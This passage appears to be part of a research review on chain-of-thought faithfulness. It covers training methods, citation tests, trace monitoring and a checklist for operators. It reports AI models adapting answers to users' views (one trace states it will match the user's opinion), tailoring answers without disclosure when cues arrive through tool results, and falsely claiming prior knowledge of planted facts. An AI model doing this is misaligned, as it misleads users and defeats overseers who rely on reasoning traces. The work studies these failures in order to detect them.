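Rewarding the model for mentioning hints raised disclosure more than any other method in the table, but it lowered accuracy and both dependence scores. A model can therefore get better at reporting what influenced its answers while those answers depend less on its reasoning.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a broader kind of disclosure. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and predicts what the first model would answer if the question changed, for example if a hint were removed. When the prediction is wrong, the first model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its trace, stating the hint's influence, so that the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes traces that led to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely.

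For gpt-oss-120b on a set of logic questions, the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In a question about someone who ate their husband's last donut, the trained model first gives reasons why this was wrong. It then writes that it will adjust its answer to match the user's opinion, and answers that eating the donut was fine.

The method worked less well for other changes. When the changes to the questions were more general, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. For hints against an answer, a score that combines detection and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. The model's own accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points. A reward for right answers, which the training did not include,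 might have prevented this.

These tests measure how well a trace helps someone predict the model's behaviour, not whether its answers depend on the trace. In the donut trace, the model discloses the user's influence, but its answer may still have come directly from the user's remark rather than through the trace.

### Accuracy and "faithfulness" with retrieved passages

Two methods train models to reason over retrieved passages, and both reportedly improve accuracy and faithfulness. The first, VERITAS, builds on Search-R1, an agent that alternates between writing thoughts, searching and reading the results before it answers. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that a small change to Search-R1's training, an extra reward for correct formatting, could leave its answers almost unconnected to its thoughts. Over seven question sets, standard Search-R1 answered 43.1%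 of questions exactly right, and the answer appeared in its last thought 80.8% of the time. With the extra reward, it got 43.6% right, but the answer appeared in its last thought only 15.0% of the time. This version often searched again without discussing the results, until it ran out of turns and had to answer.

Even standard Search-R1 sometimes gave an answer that its thoughts didn't support. When asked for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband, the agent wrote in its last thought that the search results had no information about him. It then answered "partner", a word that referred to her son in the results.

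VERITAS adds a small reward when a judge model classifies a thought as reflecting the retrieved text. Some versions also reward answers that appear in the last thought. The most accurate version added only the judge-based reward and got 44.7% of questions exactly right. The share of thoughts that reflected the retrieved text rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and the share of answers that appeared in the last thought rose to 86.9%.

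The timing of the judge's reward mattered. Zhou and colleagues rewarded only right answers during the first pass through the training data, then phased in the judge's reward. When they applied the judge's reward from the start, 76.6% of thoughts considered the retrieved text, but accuracy was only 43.3%. So there was still some trade-off with accuracy, although considering the retrieved text is different from trace dependence.

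Passing the judge's test also doesn't establish groundedness, because a model can consider a passage and misread it. Checking whether the last thought contains the answer can catch an answer that departs from the trace, as in the Goldman case, but it can't detect a redundant trace.

The second method, CRAFT, comes from *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* It trains a model to write a plan, a list of the passages it will use, its reasoning and an answer. The reward has four parts: correct format, the right passages, the right answer, and the average of four checks by a judge model. The judge checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only the listed passages and supports the answer, and whether the cited passages support the claims in the reasoning. These checks cover consistency and groundedness, and the paper states that its "faithfulness" is not a claim about the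 model's underlying computation.

The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives the share of answers that were exactly right, then the share of traces that passed the judge's overall check. The last row is for a model trained to answer without writing a trace. 2WikiMultiHopQA is another set of questions that need several passages to answer.

| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
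|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 35.8%, 58.5% | 56.5%, 83.3% | 57.9%, 76.9% |
| CRAFT without the judge's reward | 51.5%, 82.0% | 62.5%, 94.8% | 76.5%, 94.7% |
| Full CRAFT | 53.1%, 83.9% | 64.1%, 96.3% | 78.2%, 96.8% |
| Answer only | 50.0%, – | 59.8%, – | 60.3%, – |

The judge's reward for faithfulness explains only a small part of the improvement on both measures. On MuSiQue, the answer-only model came within about 3 points of full CRAFT, so training can teach a model to answer many of these questions directly from the passages. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the gap was about 18 points. But these models were trained separately, so the gaps don't show how much full CRAFT's answers depend on its own traces.

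The judge's pass rate can also differ widely from accuracy. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on a version of CRAFT without the plan got none of the questions exactly right, yet between 84% and 91% of its traces passed. A 3-billion-parameter model trained without the list of passages got 53.1% of HotpotQA right, but only 7.3% of its traces passed. The same judge model supplied the training reward and the final scores. On 500 MuSiQue traces, its individual checks agreed with human reviewers 93% of the time on average. That agreement makes it a reasonable judge of the text but doesn't show where the answer came from.

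### How the methods compare

The methods that tested trace dependence did so without retrieved passages, while those that used passages didn't test dependence.

| Method | Training signal | Main properties measured | Retrieved passages | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update Mask, Gradient Mask, CoT Gradient and FACT | Usual task reward, with a changed update | Dependence and disclosure | No | Little overall cost; CoT Gradient did better with wrong hints in arithmetic |
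| REMUL | Listener agreement, then correct answers | Dependence and disclosure | No | Up 1.8 points for Qwen3-14B |
| Counterfactual simulation training | Traces that help predict other answers | Disclosure and predictability | No | Usually down 1 to 2 points |
| VERITAS | Right answers and thoughts that consider the passages | Use of passages in the trace, and agreement between trace and answer | Yes | Up 1.6 points |
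| CRAFT | Right answers, format, citations and a judge's checks | Groundedness and consistency | Yes | Up 7.6 to 20.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model |

VERITAS and CRAFT measure their accuracy gains against different baselines. VERITAS started from a method that already rewarded correct answers, whereas CRAFT's comparison model had no extra training on these question sets. Much of CRAFT's larger gain may therefore come from training on the task.

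Researchers could test whether VERITAS or CRAFT reduces the trade-off by saving traces from before and after training, then running the answer step with the trace, the passages, both, or neither. If training had moved the useful information into the trace, adding the passages back would improve accuracy only slightly. Researchers would still need a test in which the trace and passages conflict to see which one the answers follow.

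## Judging whether a stated justification can be trusted

Most people who use a reasoning model can't retrain it. They get an answer, a trace and perhaps some citations, and have to decide how far to believe the explanation. A right answer can come from unsound reasoning, the model may not have used the passage it cites, and a remark the trace doesn't mention may have influenced the answer. This is particularly true when the answer step also has passages to draw on.

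### From a right answer to sound reasoning

A correct answer is only weak evidence that the steps before it are correct. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had ten models reason through questions with the source text in their context. The questions required either facts from several passages or deductions from a single one. Human annotators labelled every step in 437 of the reasoning traces. A step passed only if the text supported all its claims or if the claims followed logically from the text, so the labels measure groundedness.

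Of the traces with at least one ungrounded step, 49.5% still reached the right answer (51.6% for questions that needed several passages and 47.3% for deduction questions). Some fully grounded traces ended in a wrong answer. Pham and colleagues picked traces on which three judge models had disagreed, so these rates may not hold for ordinary output.

The 49.5% is the chance that a flawed trace leads to a right answer, but a reader who sees a right answer needs the chance that its trace is flawed. That second chance also depends on how common flawed traces are. Suppose that half of flawed traces and 80% of clean ones lead to right answers. If 60 of 100 traces are flawed, 30 right answers will have flawed traces and 32 will have clean ones, so 48% of right answers come with a flawed trace. If only 10 are flawed, the share is 5 out of 77, or about 6%. In both cases, learning that the answer is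 right only somewhat lowers the chance of a flawed trace, from 60% to 48% in the first and from 10% to about 6% in the second.

Some flaws in a trace don't affect the answer. A trace for the Malfunkshun question could contain the false claim that *Return to Olympus* came out during Wood's lifetime and still end with the right band, because the reasoning doesn't depend on the release date. In other cases, the model may have taken the answer straight from the passages or guessed correctly on a multiple-choice question. Pham and colleagues didn't delete or edit any traces, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

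Training can make a model more accurate while making its reasoning less grounded. When Pham and colleagues rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for its answers, its score on the multi-passage questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but the share of steps that a judge model rated as grounded fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. When they also rewarded grounded steps, the score reached 40.1 and the grounded share 74.6%. With the answer-only reward, groundedness fell less in an 8-billion-parameter model and did not fall in a 4-billion-parameter model.

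Readers often don't know whether an answer is right and hope the justification will help them judge. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether it does, using 19 undergraduates and 40 competition maths problems. The students judged correctly whether an answer was right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the question and the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. Each student made eight judgements of each kind, so the gap is about 4 judgements out of 152. That is too few to show that justifications do harm, but there is no sign they helped.

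The justification did help weaker judges. It raised the accuracy of three language models that had to judge immediately, without reasoning of their own, from 55.0% to 84.8%. A justification therefore seems most useful to people who couldn't have checked the answer alone, but they are also the least able to notice a mistake in the justification.

Using a more accurate model doesn't solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues scored how well justifications help a judge to tell right answers from wrong ones, giving right and wrong answers equal weight. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, mainly because judges caught fewer of their errors. Training Tulu3.1-8B to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs had a similar effect. Before this training, justifications led judges to reject 71.7% of a group of wrong school-maths answers that they had accepted without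 justifications. Afterwards, the figure was 60.2%. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but its justifications tend to be less useful for spotting them. This fits the weak link between accuracy and faithfulness that Han and colleagues found across models.

### From a citation to real use of the source

A citation can point to a passage that supports the answer even if the model never needed that passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and helped to cause it. Most evaluations check only for support, which can be judged just by comparing the statement with the document.

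Wallat and colleagues propose two tests of causation. Changing the relevant fact in the cited document should make the model either change its statement or rely on other evidence. Adding an irrelevant document should not change the citation if the statement stays the same.

They ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for answering from retrieved documents. The model first answered real search queries with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, pasted the phrase into a different document, and had the model answer again. The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was random, 57% if it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

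For the Malfunkshun question, this would mean adding the word "Malfunkshun" to the end of a distractor about another band. If the model then cited the distractor, a reader who checked the citation would find the band's name but no evidence that Wood was its singer.

Wallat and colleagues' summary that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful is based on how often the model cited documents the researchers had doctored, and the rate for its everyday citations could be much lower. The test shows that the model attached citations partly by matching words, since it had produced the same phrase before the researchers planted the extra copy. It doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the original sources were still in the context. The study covers one model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

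A high groundedness score is not a reliable sign that the model used its sources. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions with passages from five search methods, and then without passages. The groundedness score was higher without passages (0.978) than with them (0.893 to 0.902).

Bal and Puhan call the last figure an artefact of the metric. The metric penalizes claims that contradict the supplied text, so an answer produced without any text cannot be penalized. A second score, for how directly the answer addressed the question, gave the opposite ranking, at 0.287 without passages and between 0.658 and 0.701 with them. Anyone who reported only groundedness would have concluded that retrieval made the system worse.

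A better metric could require positive support for each claim. This would fix the empty-context problem, but it still wouldn't show that the model used the passages. A model could generate its claims about Malfunkshun from its training alone and get a perfect score, because the passages happen to support those claims.

Good retrieval doesn't guarantee a grounded answer either. Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, studied a system that answers questions about Wyoming transport department documents. They replaced a single search of all documents with an agent that could run several searches, each within one category. The share of retrieved text from the right category rose from 77% to 86%, but the groundedness score fell from 0.61 to 0.35. The agent also missed more of the relevant text, which could explain part of the fall, though Subedi and colleagues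 think the main cause was combining evidence from several sources.

### From a trace's silence to the absence of influence

When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, a useful trace would show which of the two determined the answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested eight models on 200 factual questions, each with a document that gave a wrong answer. In one condition, the model's own earlier answer appeared in the conversation before the document. In another, the prompt included an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

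In 71 cases, the same model followed the document in one condition and rejected it in the other, but its reasoning hardly changed. On a similarity scale where 1 means nearly identical meaning, the two pieces of reasoning scored 0.784 on average. The average was 0.817 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.140 for reasoning about different questions. One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document called a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both times that Seki was an astronomer who had discovered a famous comet and also taught guitar, yet it accepted the document's claim in one condition and rejected it in the other.

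This result doesn't show that the document's influence was missing from the full traces, because Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. Those are exactly the phrases that would disclose what the model relied on. The comparison does show that readers can't infer a model's decision from the facts it recites.

A separate check comes closer to measuring whether models disclose the document's influence. Jeripity Venkata searched the answers that followed the document for claims that the model had known the false fact all along. The rate ranged from 3.6% for DeepSeek R1 to 15.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. When asked about The Hague with a document that placed it in Douglas County, Llama claimed to have found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska, but no such village exists. These rates are upper limits, because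 about 40% of the flagged cases were false alarms. Outright false claims of knowledge were therefore uncommon, but a trace without one can still fail to credit the document.

The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure facts, models with lower confidence were more likely to follow the document, so the rating provides some information that the recited facts don't. But it is a weak signal, since whether the model had known the fact beforehand explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence.

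Disclosure depends heavily on where the information comes from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, built a test called FACE-Eval. In one question, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model also receives cues about whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cues appear in either the user's message or a tool result, with identical wording. They are either a short summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer those views.

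When an answer matched the user's preference, a judge model checked whether the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer. This standard is stricter than disclosure, because a trace that mentions the user's politics and then just argues for one side doesn't meet it. All 15 open-weight models stated the decision less often when the information came from a tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often for raw material than for summaries.

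The gap matters less if the model rarely follows the preference in the first place, so Gema and colleagues also calculated how often an answer matched it without a stated decision. If *F* is the share of answers that match and *V* is the share of those with a stated decision, the rate is

F · (1 − V)

If *F* is 50% and *V* falls from 60% to 30%, the rate would rise from 20% to 35%. In every model, the measured rate was higher for tool results, by 3 to 21 points.

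Part of this difference may come from chance. Each preference has two sides, so an answer can match the user's side by accident, without the model having made a decision it could state. Gema and colleagues limited this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without the signs. Accidental matches would still make up a larger share of matches where the signs had less effect, which could explain some of the large gap for OLMo, since it followed tool results much less often than most of the other models. The researchers also wrote the tool call themselves, so the results may differ for a model that chooses its own searches.

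The finding applies directly to retrieved passages, because many systems deliver them as tool results. How much a reader can infer when a trace doesn't mention an influence depends on how often the model discloses real ones. Suppose a remark changes 20 of every 100 answers, and the model never mentions it when it has no effect. If the model discloses the influence in 19 of those 20 cases, 81 traces don't mention the remark, and only 1 of them, or about 1%, omits a real influence. If it discloses the influence in 8 of the 20, 92 traces don't mention the remark, and 12 of them, or 13%, omit a real influence. In the second case, the lack of a mention lowers the probability that the remark changed the answer only from 20% to 13%.

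Reading the trace may add little even for a careful reader. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna score how far each answer was tailored to the user. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it scored the tailored one higher 71% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the trace to the conversation and answer improved this by 1 to 2 percentage points when the signs came from the user, and made no clear difference when they came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 2 to 3 points in both cases.

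Asking for disclosure didn't reliably help. Telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between user messages and tool results for seven of the 15 models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unstated tailoring became more common for user messages. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points in either direction.

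### What explanations can still tell a reader

An explanation can be useful without being a complete record of what caused the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help predict its decisions in similar cases. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts what the first would decide about a patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it.

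The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions from 80% to 86%, it has added 6 of the 20 points available, for a score of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations of 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

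Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In a dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

An explanation can also have predictive value even if the answer doesn't depend on it. The models gave some explanations before the answer and others after it, and the later ones can't have caused the answer. This may not matter to someone who wants to know how a system will treat the next patient, but someone who wants to correct the system's reasoning by editing its trace needs to know whether the answer depends on that trace.

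A trace may also carry an influence that it doesn't name. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* measured this by mixing inputs from two runs, one with a hint and one without. Let p(c, t) be the probability of the hinted answer given context *c* and trace *t*, and let *c*ₕ and *t*ₕ be the context with the hint and the trace written from it. Then

direct effect = p(cₕ, t) − p(c, t)

indirect effect = p(c, tₕ) − p(c, t)

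Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model answers "Pearl Jam" with probability 0.05 when it has its original trace and no remark from the friend who wrongly suggests that band. Adding the remark while keeping the original trace raises the probability to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving the remark out but using the trace the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.65, an indirect effect of 0.60. Most of the friend's influence therefore passes through the trace, even if the trace contains only the false claim about Wood and never mentions the friend.

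With a hint from a professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Hints in metadata mostly acted directly, while marks beside an option mostly acted through the trace. The study used a judge model to pick out the traces that didn't mention the hint, but the judge found only 31% of the mentions, so some of those traces probably did mention it. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

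These results are a good reason not to call a trace unfaithful just because it doesn't mention an influence. They are less reassuring for someone who reads traces to find improper influences. If the friend's remark is the real reason for the answer, the reader won't learn that from a trace that passes on the remark's effect without mentioning it.

Low dependence on the reasoning trace can even be a good sign. In Li and colleagues' conflict tests, for example, models abandoned an outdated trace and followed the current evidence. The user then gets a better answer but may still think the old trace explains it, so it helps to judge the answer and the explanation separately.

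### Checking one system

Someone who runs a question-answering system can use the following tests to find out which of these problems it has. The examples use the Malfunkshun question, but the tests need a few hundred questions of the kind the system will face.

1. Run the system normally and store each trace, with its passages and answer. Then repeat the answer step without changing anything, to find out how often answers vary by chance.
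2. Compare the texts. Check that the passages support every step the conclusion relies on, and that the trace ends with the same answer the system gave.
3. Run the answer step in four ways: with the trace and the passages, with the trace alone, with the passages alone, and with neither. Put a short placeholder where text is missing, and keep the layout and the required answer length the same.
4. Run the conflict test, swapping traces between the original passages and a version that names Soundgarden instead of Malfunkshun.
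5. Test the citations. Change the sentence about Wood's earlier band in the cited passage, and separately paste "Malfunkshun" into a distractor.
6. Plant a known influence. Put the friend's remark about Pearl Jam in the user's message, then put the same words in a retrieved passage instead. Count how often each version changes the answer and how often the trace mentions it.

The third test is the most informative, because it covers the answer step with and without the added passages. For a single question, the results support these conclusions:

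| Trace and passages | Trace alone | Passages alone | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunkshun | Malfunkshun | Another answer | The answer needed the trace, so the trace is a credible part of the explanation. |
| Malfunkshun | Malfunkshun | Malfunkshun | Either source was enough. The trace agrees with the answer but may not have produced it. |
| Malfunkshun | Pearl Jam | Malfunkshun | The passages corrected the trace. The answer may be trustworthy, but the trace doesn't explain it. |
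| Malfunkshun | Another answer | Another answer | The answer needed both. The trace explains part of it, perhaps by identifying Wood. |
| Pearl Jam | Pearl Jam | Malfunkshun | The trace misled the model. It helps to explain the answer, which is wrong. |

If the model also answers "Malfunkshun" without the passages or the trace, the answer may come from its training data. Replacing the real names with invented ones throughout the question, passages and trace rules this out.

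The deletion score is the share of answers, over the whole set of questions, that change when the trace is removed. There are two scores to compare, one without passages at the answer step and one with them. Suppose adding the passages raises accuracy from 68% to 80% and lowers the deletion score from 80% to 30%. With 200 questions, the 95% margin on the second score is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 6 points either way, so the drop is far too large to be chance. The score also has to be well above the share of answers that change in the first test, where the input stays the same. If that share is 8%, a deletion score of 10% means very little.

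In this system, the passages improve the answers, and fewer of them depend on the trace. Users should check an answer against the passages and use the trace to find where to look. If accuracy rose while the deletion score stayed high, they could rely on the trace more, provided it also passed the comparison with the passages. If both fell, the added passages would be doing harm at the answer step, and the operator should try removing the distractors or withholding the passages from that step. If neither changed much, the trace probably already contained what the model needed.

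The conflict test helps with questions that the model could answer from either the trace or the passages alone. If its answers mostly follow the trace, an outdated trace is dangerous. If they mostly follow the passages, a correct answer may appear beside a trace that supports a different one, so the system should write a new trace whenever its evidence changes. The operator has to run this test in the layout the system uses, because the layout alone can determine which source the answer follows.

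A citation deserves some trust if changing the cited sentence changes the answer and the model doesn't cite a distractor when the band's name is added to it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have other support, such as the second passage or its own memory, so the citation can be correct without being the reason for the answer. If the model cites the distractor, readers have to check that each cited passage contains the evidence, not just matching words.

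An operator can plant a remark in user messages and in retrieved text, and measure for each how often the reasoning trace mentions the remark when it changed the answer. If traces nearly always mention it, the absence of a similar remark from a trace is evidence that it didn't change the answer. If traces mention the remark when it appears in the user's message but not when it appears in retrieved text, the absence of a retrieved passage from a trace is little evidence either way. To find out how an unmentioned remark affected the answer, the operator can pair the remark with the trace produced without it, which measures the direct effect, then pair the original context with the trace produced with the remark, which measures the indirect effect through the reasoning, and compare the two.

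These tests don't fully work if the provider hides the reasoning trace and shows only a summary. Deleting the summary shows only whether the answer depends on the summary, and the model may have relied on reasoning that the summary leaves out. The results also apply only to the model version, search tool and kinds of question tested. To check a single important answer, a user with access to the trace can make three short extra calls that rerun the answer step without the passages, without the trace, and without both.
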